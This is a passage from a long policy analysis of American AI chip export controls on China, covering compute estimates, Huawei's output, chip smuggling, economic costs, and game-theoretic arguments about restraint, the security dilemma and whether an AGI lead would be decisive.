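Military planning could make both the restrictions and the strategy documents harsher, without either causing the other. An official who expects a war over Taiwan has reason both to write about Chinese threats and to withhold chips. This explains much of the October 2022 rule, which BIS justified mainly by citing weapons, and the Xeon restriction of 2015, which came before most of the race language. It does not explain why the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, citing a military danger, and then traded the restriction away in July.

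Elections are a weaker explanation. The AI Now Institute observed that the idea of an AI race appeals to both parties, so a candidate gains little by promoting it more than an opponent does. The major chip rules also do not follow the electoral calendar. The first came a month before the 2022 midterms, the second in October 2023, when no national election was near, and the third in December 2024, after the Democrats had lost the presidential election. Elections probably affect timing slightly, and the Republican losses in November 2026 may have influenced when the remote-access rule was issued.

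In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans. R1 cannot explain anything that happened before 2025, and its effect on later policy is easy to overstate. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety the day R1 was released, but he had promised during the campaign to do so on his first day in office. R1 then gave the administration a new argument for the decision. Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies while China did nothing similar.

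Beliefs about AGI better explain the differences between administrations. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, according to Transformer, senior Biden officials increasingly thought that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain lasting dominance. On that view, keeping chips from China for even two years could be decisive. Several of Trump's advisers disagreed. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". To someone who doesn't expect AGI soon, selling chips abroad looks like winning customers. Both administrations spoke of a race with China, but Biden's tightened the controls and Trump's loosened them.

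This explanation fits the years after 2022 better than the first controls, which BIS issued a month before ChatGPT appeared. Some of the people behind those controls had thought about advanced AI for years, but their careers are only indirect evidence of what they expected them to do. The explanation also doesn't account for the remote-access rule of November 2026. The administration that wrote that rule had earlier allowed H20 sales, and the most immediate reasons for the rule were a gap in the existing controls, a scandal at Nvidia and a summit three days away.

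## Do the controls slow Chinese AI or speed its independence?

The controls do both. They have left China with much less compute than it could otherwise have bought, and its best models are probably six to nine months behind American ones. They have also led Chinese companies to replace American technology faster than they otherwise would have. A company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has both less compute this year and a stronger reason to help pay for Huawei's next chips.

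### How much compute China has

Since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The estimate comes from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. Epoch counts chips by location, so the Nvidia chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia don't count toward China's share. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, the writer Dan Wang also puts the American advantage at roughly sevenfold.

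The gap between the largest sites is wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimates that the campus has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and expects this to reach 141,000 by early 2028.

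China appears to be far shorter of chips than of buildings and electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data centres in China, against 56 in the United States by the end of 2026. That is over 40 percent of the American total, but China has only about a seventh as much AI compute. The comparison is rough, because many data centres do non-AI work and published estimates of China's capacity differ fifteenfold.

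How much of this shortage the controls caused depends on what China would have bought without them. The Institute for Progress estimated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026. If it approved exports of the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, the ratio would fall below four. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that argues for keeping the controls, estimates that sales of three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That number is plausible, since exporters have applied to send China more chips than that.

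Both calculations assume that China would take the chips, but its government has been discouraging purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a stalemate at customs in 2026. American rules required Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing had told technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Nvidia had licences and orders but had not yet shipped any chips.

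Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese AI companies lack capital as well as compute. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without the controls, therefore, China would have had less compute than the United States, though the gap would probably have been smaller.

### Huawei's chips and the memory they need

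Huawei is China's main alternative to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, and its new Ascend 950DT does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's four-year-old H100. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output for 2026 comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much compute. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent of American production, from the Institute for Progress.

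Huawei's chips are weak partly because of the controls on lithography machines. SMIC, which makes them, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre of silicon, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Production volume is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Making millions of Ascend dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) each month would take at most 20,000 of those wafers.

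High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch's estimate of where Huawei gets the memory for its 1.5 million chips shows how little of it China can yet make:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

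Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the Biden administration restricted it in December 2024. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, so the control is only now having its full effect. It would have seemed to be failing if judged by Huawei's output in 2025.

In Epoch's model, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, goes from 30,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over what Chinese suppliers can offer Huawei would then shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold. But Nvidia is also getting more computing out of each gigabyte, and its advantage there would grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold. Multiplied together, these figures give a total gap that would fall from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. If Huawei relied on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would therefore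 make about 1 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2028.

Even with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips, Epoch forecasts that Huawei will produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects from Nvidia in 2028. These forecasts could be far off because the Chinese industry receives enormous state support, but only a very large error would put Huawei ahead of Nvidia.

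### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has supplied China with many of the chips the controls were meant to keep out. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 traders had smuggled in chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s, about a third of the country's AI compute.

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch made two estimates, one from the export side and one from the Chinese market. For the first, it added up the quantities alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then subtracted some for chips that may never have reached China and added a larger number for undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume a seller typically handles. The two methods gave fairly close medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

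The range is still wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because investigators may detect anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of smuggling. At the top of the range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled.

Trade records support the idea that many shipments go undetected. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, traced only $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, in 50 shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.

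Tighter controls make smuggling more profitable. During the American ban on the H20, from April to July 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, according to a Financial Times report that Epoch cites. Resellers may charge 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so for buyers with good contacts the controls work somewhat like a heavy tax.

Epoch's total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. In the Institute for Progress forecast reported by The Straits Times, rented chips would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips only 7 percent. The smaller share does not necessarily mean that smuggling will decline, because the forecast's total includes rented chips and two more years of growth.

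The forecast came before the remote-access rule of November 2026, which was meant to close the rental route. China could lose much of that third if BIS enforces the rule strictly, but rather little if BIS grants many licences or Chinese companies spread their work over many small clusters that stay under the threshold. Some companies that lose the legal and convenient option of renting may turn to smugglers.

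### How far behind are the models?

Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also puts the gap at up to nine months, and blames export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation from stronger models.

The gap may have grown. In a public debate in June 2025, Paul Triolo said most experts thought Chinese companies were only three months behind (Mitchell, 2025, *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership*). But Triolo was arguing against the controls, and these estimates do not rest on a common test. They are better evidence that Chinese developers have failed to catch up than that they are falling steadily behind.

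China is only months behind despite a sevenfold disadvantage in compute, partly because a follower can study published methods and use distillation. Chinese developers have also become good at using less computation. LongCat 2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them at a time. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) calculates that training would have taken 33 times as much computation if every parameter had been active throughout.

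Measuring the lead in months also leaves out some uses of compute. Cunningham notes that the final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop a model, and that experiments use most of the rest. Companies also need chips to serve their customers. A Chinese laboratory can therefore release an impressive model and still be unable to test as many ideas, or sell to as many people, as an American competitor.

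Chinese developers disagree about how much the chip shortage hurts. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," a remark quoted by a supporter of the controls in the 2025 debate. DeepSeek sought money from outside institutions for the first time in July 2026, so capital may matter more to it now. Several technology leaders also played down hopes of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). But an executive at Huawei, which sells AI chips itself, said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the restrictions (Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*).

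DeepSeek's experience suggests the executive was too optimistic. When it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. By 2026 Liang was more positive. In a leaked talk with investors, he said DeepSeek had received about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to roughly 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

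Cunningham finds the four-to-one ratio reasonable for running finished models, which depends heavily on how quickly a chip can read its memory. Training the largest models requires far more arithmetic and constant communication between chips, and he thinks matching one Nvidia GB300 at that takes eight to ten Huawei chips. A model the size of Kimi K3, one of China's best, would take about 49 days to train on 50,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, and could theoretically take five on the same number of GB300s.

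That is slow but possible. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Cunningham considers technically plausible. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is respectable but well below the best American models.

### Is China replacing American technology faster?

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, at least by the chips' rated performance, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports after the United States restricted its H20 chip. Huawei now expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026. Its domestic rivals are growing too, including Cambricon, which shipped an estimated 142,000 AI chips in 2025. The memory maker CXMT went public in 2026, and its shares rose nearly 500 percent on the first day. The internet company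 ByteDance has agreed to buy $7 billion of CXMT's memory.

China wanted its own chip industry for years before the controls, and its government now steers buyers away from Nvidia, so the controls are not the only cause of its move toward independence. But they have clearly added customers for Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* observes that these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Each company that moves its work to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults in their software, which Huawei can then fix. Epoch thinks this cycle could keep improving the software, but also says that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

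Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a similar effect in software, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Developers who want to change or build on a project there usually start by copying it, which is called "forking". They counted forks in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

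Around these events, weekly forks (copies) of repositories related to large language models rose by an average of 143 per 1,000 repositories in the group linked to China and 12 per 1,000 in the group linked to the United States. The difference was largest around the events that restricted access to advanced chips.

Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and there are several reasons not to read it as an effect of the controls:

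- Other things happened in the same weeks. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after that month's controls, and many developers would have copied it anyway. The researchers also compared language-model projects with other software, which helps to rule out a general rise in Chinese activity but not a burst of interest in language models.
- The CHIPS Act mainly paid for factories in the United States, so a response to it is not necessarily a response to a restriction.
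- The researchers inferred a developer's country from the time of day. They assigned forks made up to hour 17 to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes most of the European working day.
- Copying an open model is not the same as giving up American technology. Chinese developers copied American open models in large numbers too.

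The same study's evidence from research papers bears more directly on chip shortages. After the 2022 controls, China's output of papers on compressing models and on training and running them with less computing rose relative to that of the United States. Researchers short of chips have an obvious reason to work on these problems, but cheaper AI appeals to everyone, and this evidence has no comparison group free of the controls.

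### What the controls cost American companies

Nvidia has lost the most. In the quarter after the H20 restriction, its sales of that chip fell by $4 billion, and it sold none in China. But it had plenty of other customers, and its data-centre computing revenue that quarter was still $33.8 billion, 50 percent more than a year earlier. The company later told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market and left the country out of its forecasts.

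Other companies may lose more from waiting for licences than from being refused them. In the March 2026 survey by CSIS, a third of firms reported average reviews of more than 300 days, and 54 percent said delays had lost them business. CSIS also reports that 62 percent had damaged relationships with customers, 58 percent had lost customers to foreign competitors, and 42 percent had more than $10 million in exports waiting for a decision. Some of these are probably percentages of only the firms that lost business, since 58 percent of all firms could hardly have lost customers if only 54 percent lost business.

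CSIS does not separate license applications for China from the rest, so its survey measures the harm from slow licensing as well as from the China policy. The government could reduce the delays by hiring more staff or setting deadlines, without letting China buy any chip that it now blocks.

### What China's controls have done

China's restrictions can cause shortages within weeks, as they did for American carmakers in 2025. Buyers of some minerals have almost no alternative suppliers, because China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite.

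The best recent figures are for Japan, on which China imposed targeted export controls in January 2026. Over the first two months, Chinese exports of the controlled goods to Japan fell by 43 percent and rare earth shipments by 78 percent, according to CSIS. Japan turns Chinese rare earths and specialty metals into parts and materials for American defence, car and chip companies, so CSIS expects the disruption to reach the United States if it lasts. Because two months is a short period and Japanese importers may have had stocks, the figures are better evidence of how sharply China can cut supply than of damage to Japanese factories.

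There is less evidence on prices. The Chinese price of a magnet material jumped 40 percent in August 2025, although one might expect export restrictions to lower prices in China by keeping minerals there.

The American controls do damage more gradually than a magnet shortage, by limiting how much China can build over several years. A carmaker without magnets has to stop production, while a Chinese AI company without new Nvidia chips can keep using its old ones, rent others or buy from Huawei.

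### The case for and against tight controls

The best case for tight controls holds even if China eventually becomes self-sufficient. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, argued in the 2025 debate that the controls' effect grows over time, and the memory shortage is a good example. Controls on chipmaking equipment or components are also harder to evade than controls on finished chips, because a smuggled GPU works as soon as someone plugs it in, while a smuggled lithography machine needs years of parts and maintenance.

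Supporters add that the drive for self-reliance began before the controls and would continue without them. If so, selling China more Nvidia chips would give its developers a great deal of compute and delay Huawei only modestly. The delay could be very small at the moment. As long as memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make, selling Nvidia chips to Alibaba does not reduce Huawei's output, because another Chinese customer will buy the Ascend chips that Alibaba doesn't.

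Lutnick's point about keeping Chinese developers on American technology gives critics a stronger argument, because the controls send both programmers and revenue to Huawei. Triolo argued that the controls had forced Chinese companies to work together and become more competitive. Cunningham, who is less critical of the controls, thinks they increasingly affect how Chinese developers design models and clusters, but no longer determine whether those developers can build them.

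The controls also have drawbacks outside the chip industry. Susan Thornton, a former senior American diplomat, warned in the same debate that they could alienate allies and had dragged Taiwan, already the most sensitive issue between the two countries, into the dispute over AI. These drawbacks are hard to compare with a lead measured in months, and most compute estimates that support tight controls leave them out.

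How to weigh these effects depends heavily on how fast AI advances. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems would rapidly speed up AI research. It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, or in the late 2030s if it becomes strict. On that timetable, Chinese independence would come too late to matter much, even if the controls encouraged it. But the paper also accepts that China will be in a strong position if the rapid advance comes only in the 2030s.

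## Does one side's gain have to be the other's loss?

The case for the controls depends partly on whether the competition is zero-sum. Keeping China a few months behind is worth large sacrifices if the leader in AI will dominate the other country, but much smaller ones if both can benefit from the technology. Governments' beliefs also matter, because believing the contest is zero-sum can make both sides worse off even if it isn't.

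### A game of restraint

A simple game illustrates the point. Two governments each choose either to restrain themselves or to restrict what the other can buy. The payoffs are invented, and each pair lists the United States' payoff first.

| | China restrains itself | China restricts |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| United States restricts | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the United States expects China to hold back, it should hold back too, since that yields 4 rather than 3. If it expects China to restrict, it should also restrict, since that yields 2 rather than 1. China faces the same choice. Mutual restraint is therefore stable as long as each side expects it from the other, but so is mutual restriction. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

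Now suppose that each government subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. A government cares only about its own payoff when k = 0, and minds a rival's gain as much as it values an equal gain of its own when k = 1. Mutual restraint is now worth 4 − 4k to each side, and restricting alone is worth 3 − k. Restraint remains the best response to restraint only if 4 − 4k is at least 3 − k, so k can be at most 1/3.

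| k | Both restrain | Restrict alone | Both restrict | Restrain alone | Confidence needed in the other's restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Even certainty is not enough |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | Even certainty is not enough |

When k is above 1/3, each government does better by restricting, whatever the other does. Between 1/3 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma: both governments would prefer mutual restraint, but each restricts anyway. At k = 1, the game is zero-sum, and a truce is worth no more than mutual restriction.

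The underlying payoffs don't change, so the two countries end up with 2 each instead of 4 only because they resent each other's gains. One resentful government is enough to cause this. If k is 0.5 for the United States and 0 for China, the United States restricts whatever China does, and China's best response is to restrict too. American officials could then cite the Chinese restrictions as proof that China had been hostile all along. The same would happen with the roles reversed.

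*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has a similar term, a "rivalry coefficient" that subtracts the rival's AI capability from one's own, and concludes that both countries will race and neglect safety. But the formula counts only capability, so a government following it would race even if the coefficient were zero. The conclusion therefore depends more on what the formula counts than on rivalry.

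### What the game leaves out

The result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If restricting alone were worth 5 instead of 3, both governments would restrict even with k at zero. An American official who expects the Chinese army to use Nvidia's chips might well choose 5. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma of this kind. The paper disputes that assumption, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

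A government can also have a high k because it faces a real danger, rather than out of spite. A sensible government would have a higher k for a rival's new missile than for its new cancer drug, because only the missile threatens it.

A real government also cannot always see what the other is doing. When American officials complained in 2025 that China was slow to approve rare earth licences, it was hard to tell whether the delay was a hidden restriction or ordinary paperwork. NIPP expects agreements with China to harm the United States more than they harm China, because it thinks China would evade them. In the game, that outcome would give the United States 1 and China 3.

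Governments also meet many times, and repetition can change the kind of game they are in. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful ones earn 1. But recklessness builds up a risk of losing everything. Over a whole game, two careful players expect 59 points each, and two reckless ones expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes about 13 percent, both would do better by being careful, even though recklessness still earns them more points in each round.

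The table also omits third countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies can undercut a restriction. Interests differ within the United States and China too, and a company or ministry may gain from a restriction that makes its country poorer. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does.

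### The security dilemma

Players in the game rank its outcomes in the same order as in the Stag Hunt, which the political scientist Robert Jervis borrowed from Rousseau in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Hunters who work together catch a stag and eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he still eats, but the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, yet each may chase the rabbit for fear that another hunter will.

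The security dilemma further complicates relations between states. Jervis illustrates it with the naval rivalry before the First World War. Britain needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also seize German colonies and trade. Jervis thinks the British were right to see the German fleet as a weapon aimed at them, but that they often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

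Leaders who don't understand the dilemma make it worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that only a nation planning an attack had reason to fear the NATO treaty. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of a planned attack. An American official could make the same mistake today by arguing that because the chip controls are aimed only at military uses, China's anger must reveal military plans. But Jervis thought restraint could also be a mistake. In the 1930s British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, and their policy "helped destroy Europe".

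Jervis expected cooperation to be easier when a state would lose little if the other side cheated, and when outsiders could tell defensive measures from offensive ones. American magnet stockpiles and refineries fit both conditions well. They protect American factories and harm China only by weakening its bargaining position. But a chip ban protects the United States only by making China weaker. Chips also have both civilian and military uses, which makes them hard to classify as offensive or defensive.

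Jervis also thought that cooperation was easier when governments split a large bargain into small ones, because neither side then loses much if the other breaks one. China's two-month extension of its mineral suspension fits this description, although it leaves less time to plan.

Sometimes a government doesn't even consider restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, or if both did, but did not mention the possibility that neither would.

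Talk of an AI race can hide the same possibility. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. In the game, rhetoric can raise k, or lower each side's confidence in the other, before either has restricted anything. But they thought some of the competition was real, since companies were competing for a limited number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead.

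In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further, arguing that the race metaphor "manufactures" a security dilemma because each country takes the other's investment as a sign of aggression and each new round of investment as proof that the contest is real. They give the metaphor too much weight, since Chinese officials would have wanted their own chips after the ZTE ban whatever words Americans had used.

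In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser to President Obama, puts more emphasis on actions. He asks whether American restrictions and statements together strengthened China's economic nationalists enough to win support for an extremely expensive chip programme, but says "we may never know."

### Would a lead in AGI be decisive?

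Some people believe that AGI would make the contest nearly zero-sum whatever anyone's attitude. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination", according to *counter considerations on ai arms races*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written more modestly of "robust military superiority". The argument goes roughly like this:

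1. AI systems take over AI research, so a lead of a few months grows instead of closing.
2. The leading country uses its systems to find the other's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that nothing gets through.
3. The other country can no longer deter an attack with nuclear weapons and has to accept the leader's terms.

If all this is true, selling chips to China is dangerous however much Nvidia earns from it. Späth (2026) takes a similar view in *The Great AI Game*, calling AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the two superpowers. He thinks other countries can manage well without building the best models, because open models catch up within months. But China builds many of those open models, and if it can catch up within months too, being first is worth less than he suggests.

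Even a small chance of a decisive lead can change which choice is better for a government. Suppose that restricting alone also gave it some chance of a lead worth 20 points. If that chance were above 5 percent, restricting would be the better response to the other side's restraint, even with k at zero. An official can therefore think a decisive lead is unlikely and still want tight controls. But if restricting alone also brought a 2.5 percent chance of a war in which the government lost 40 points, that would cancel out a 5 percent chance of the lead. Nobody knows any of these probabilities well enough to settle the matter this way.

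Critics have challenged all three steps. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead would last, because knowledge about AI leaks out. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. DeepSeek was able to release a model of the same type four months later, because competitors knew where to look once they knew that the method worked. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, and spies could take even more.

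Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines, which depend on factories and skills that nobody can download. The American lead in compute is partly of this kind. Arbel and Tokson concede that self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow it. That forecast is reasonable but unproven, and even a short lead could be decisive if the leader used it at once.

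The political scientist James Fearon disputes the second step because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks an attacker could reach.

The third step assumes that the losing country won't attack before it has lost. States that feared a rival's growing power have sometimes attacked first. Rendall and co-authors think this is fairly unlikely for now, because leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think it would become more likely if one side could see the other's AI improving extremely fast, and they note that Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.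 They apply this to Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to build up a lead, use part of it to work on safety and then negotiate from strength. For the plan to work, China must let all this happen and then accept an American safety regime, or the United States must disarm it with acceptable losses.

Even a winner-takes-all race would not be strictly zero-sum, because both countries could lose, through a war or by losing control of the AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this with two states that choose between racing and pausing. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on expert surveys. Both states race if they care little about catastrophe compared with winning, and both pause if they care enough. In between, there is often a range where each will pause only if it trusts the other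 to pause too, as in the Stag Hunt. The smaller the winner's advantage, the less the states need to fear catastrophe for a joint pause to be stable.

Roussel and colleagues also find a less comfortable case, in which the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The model shows that a pause can be in a state's own interest, but it cannot show that this is true today.

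Experts also disagree about whether moving slowly is safer. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, and that faster development could therefore make the world more stable. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition "invites disaster".

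A decisive lead in AGI is possible, but only if self-improving AI advances fast enough to overcome leaks and shortages, nuclear deterrence fails, and a government is willing to exploit the result. Arbel and Tokson point out that a lasting victory would mean conquering China, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Few American officials who talk about winning the race have said they want any of these. China has set no date or budget for AGI.

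### Four kinds of competition

Military AI comes closest to zero-sum, since an army has an advantage only in relation to an opponent. Any army that might have to face a system like Maven, which the Pentagon uses for targeting, has reason to worry. Späth reports that in tests, 20 people using Maven worked as fast as a cell of 2,000 had in the Iraq War. Maven later helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets in 24 hours.

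But rival armies share an interest in avoiding accidents. Edelman's example is an aircraft shot down by a system that used AI, where neither government can explain what happened. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides prefer a limit they can verify to an arms race, but such a limit is hard to secure because each would most like to build the weapons while the other holds back.

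Developers in both countries share much more of the gain from frontier models. Kyle Chan of Brookings says many American developers like Chinese models, which are cheap and easy to adapt, while many Chinese developers love using Anthropic's Claude. Some American companies run Chinese models because they cost about 5 percent as much as American ones, according to Edelman. The exception is hacking, where a six-month lead could matter a great deal, though it could hardly matter at all in translating documents. Chan thinks it would be bad for the United States if China were first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and could test it on American cyber defences.

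Economic use is the least zero-sum of the four. If AI helps a clinic in Sichuan diagnose patients, nobody in Ohio is worse off. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) treats AI as a possible source of broad economic growth. Companies do compete for customers, but Arbel and Tokson argue that customers switch easily between AI models, so an early lead in sales may not last. If they are right, the White House has a weaker case that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards, although chips and the software written for them are harder to replace than models. Growth can also pay for weapons, so a government that expects a war will not treat its rival's economic gains as harmless.

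Both sides gain from supply chains while trade flows, but a country can use them as a weapon by stopping it. Jervis warned that when cooperation brings large gains, a side that can credibly threaten to end it can exploit the other. He compared this to the game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way but a collision is the worst outcome for both. Chicken describes October 2025 better than the Stag Hunt does, because each government threatened severe restrictions and both drew back before most of them took effect.

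Trade does not guarantee peace, either. The United States was Japan's most important trading partner before the Second World War.

### Does "arms race" fit?

The term partly fits military AI but fits the other three kinds of competition poorly. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, and predicted many military races among many countries instead of a single race between two. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, a forum of scholars, similarly describes overlapping contests in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. According to Luisa Rodriguez's interview summary, the military analyst Paul Scharre prefers "adoption competition" because AI makes up only about 1 percent of the American defence budget. That percentage may understate the contest, since armies can buy AI that companies have already paid to develop.

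An arms race loses its purpose when the rival stops, but if China stopped building data centres, the leading American AI companies would still compete with one another. Chan expects American technology companies to spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing in 2027, and attributes this to a race among American laboratories to reach AGI first.

Rendall and co-authors observe that the race to build nuclear weapons was much more secretive than anything in AI so far, and that governments controlled the technology far more tightly. Yet even that race was not entirely zero-sum. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

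Nobody can count AI capability the way governments could count a rival's battleships and missiles, and tests of it are often wrong. Two governments may therefore each believe that they are ahead or that they are about to fall behind.

When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States was strong enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that fear of a German bomb had earlier been one reason for the American atomic programme. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first atomic test, but the war with Japan and the atomic programme both continued.

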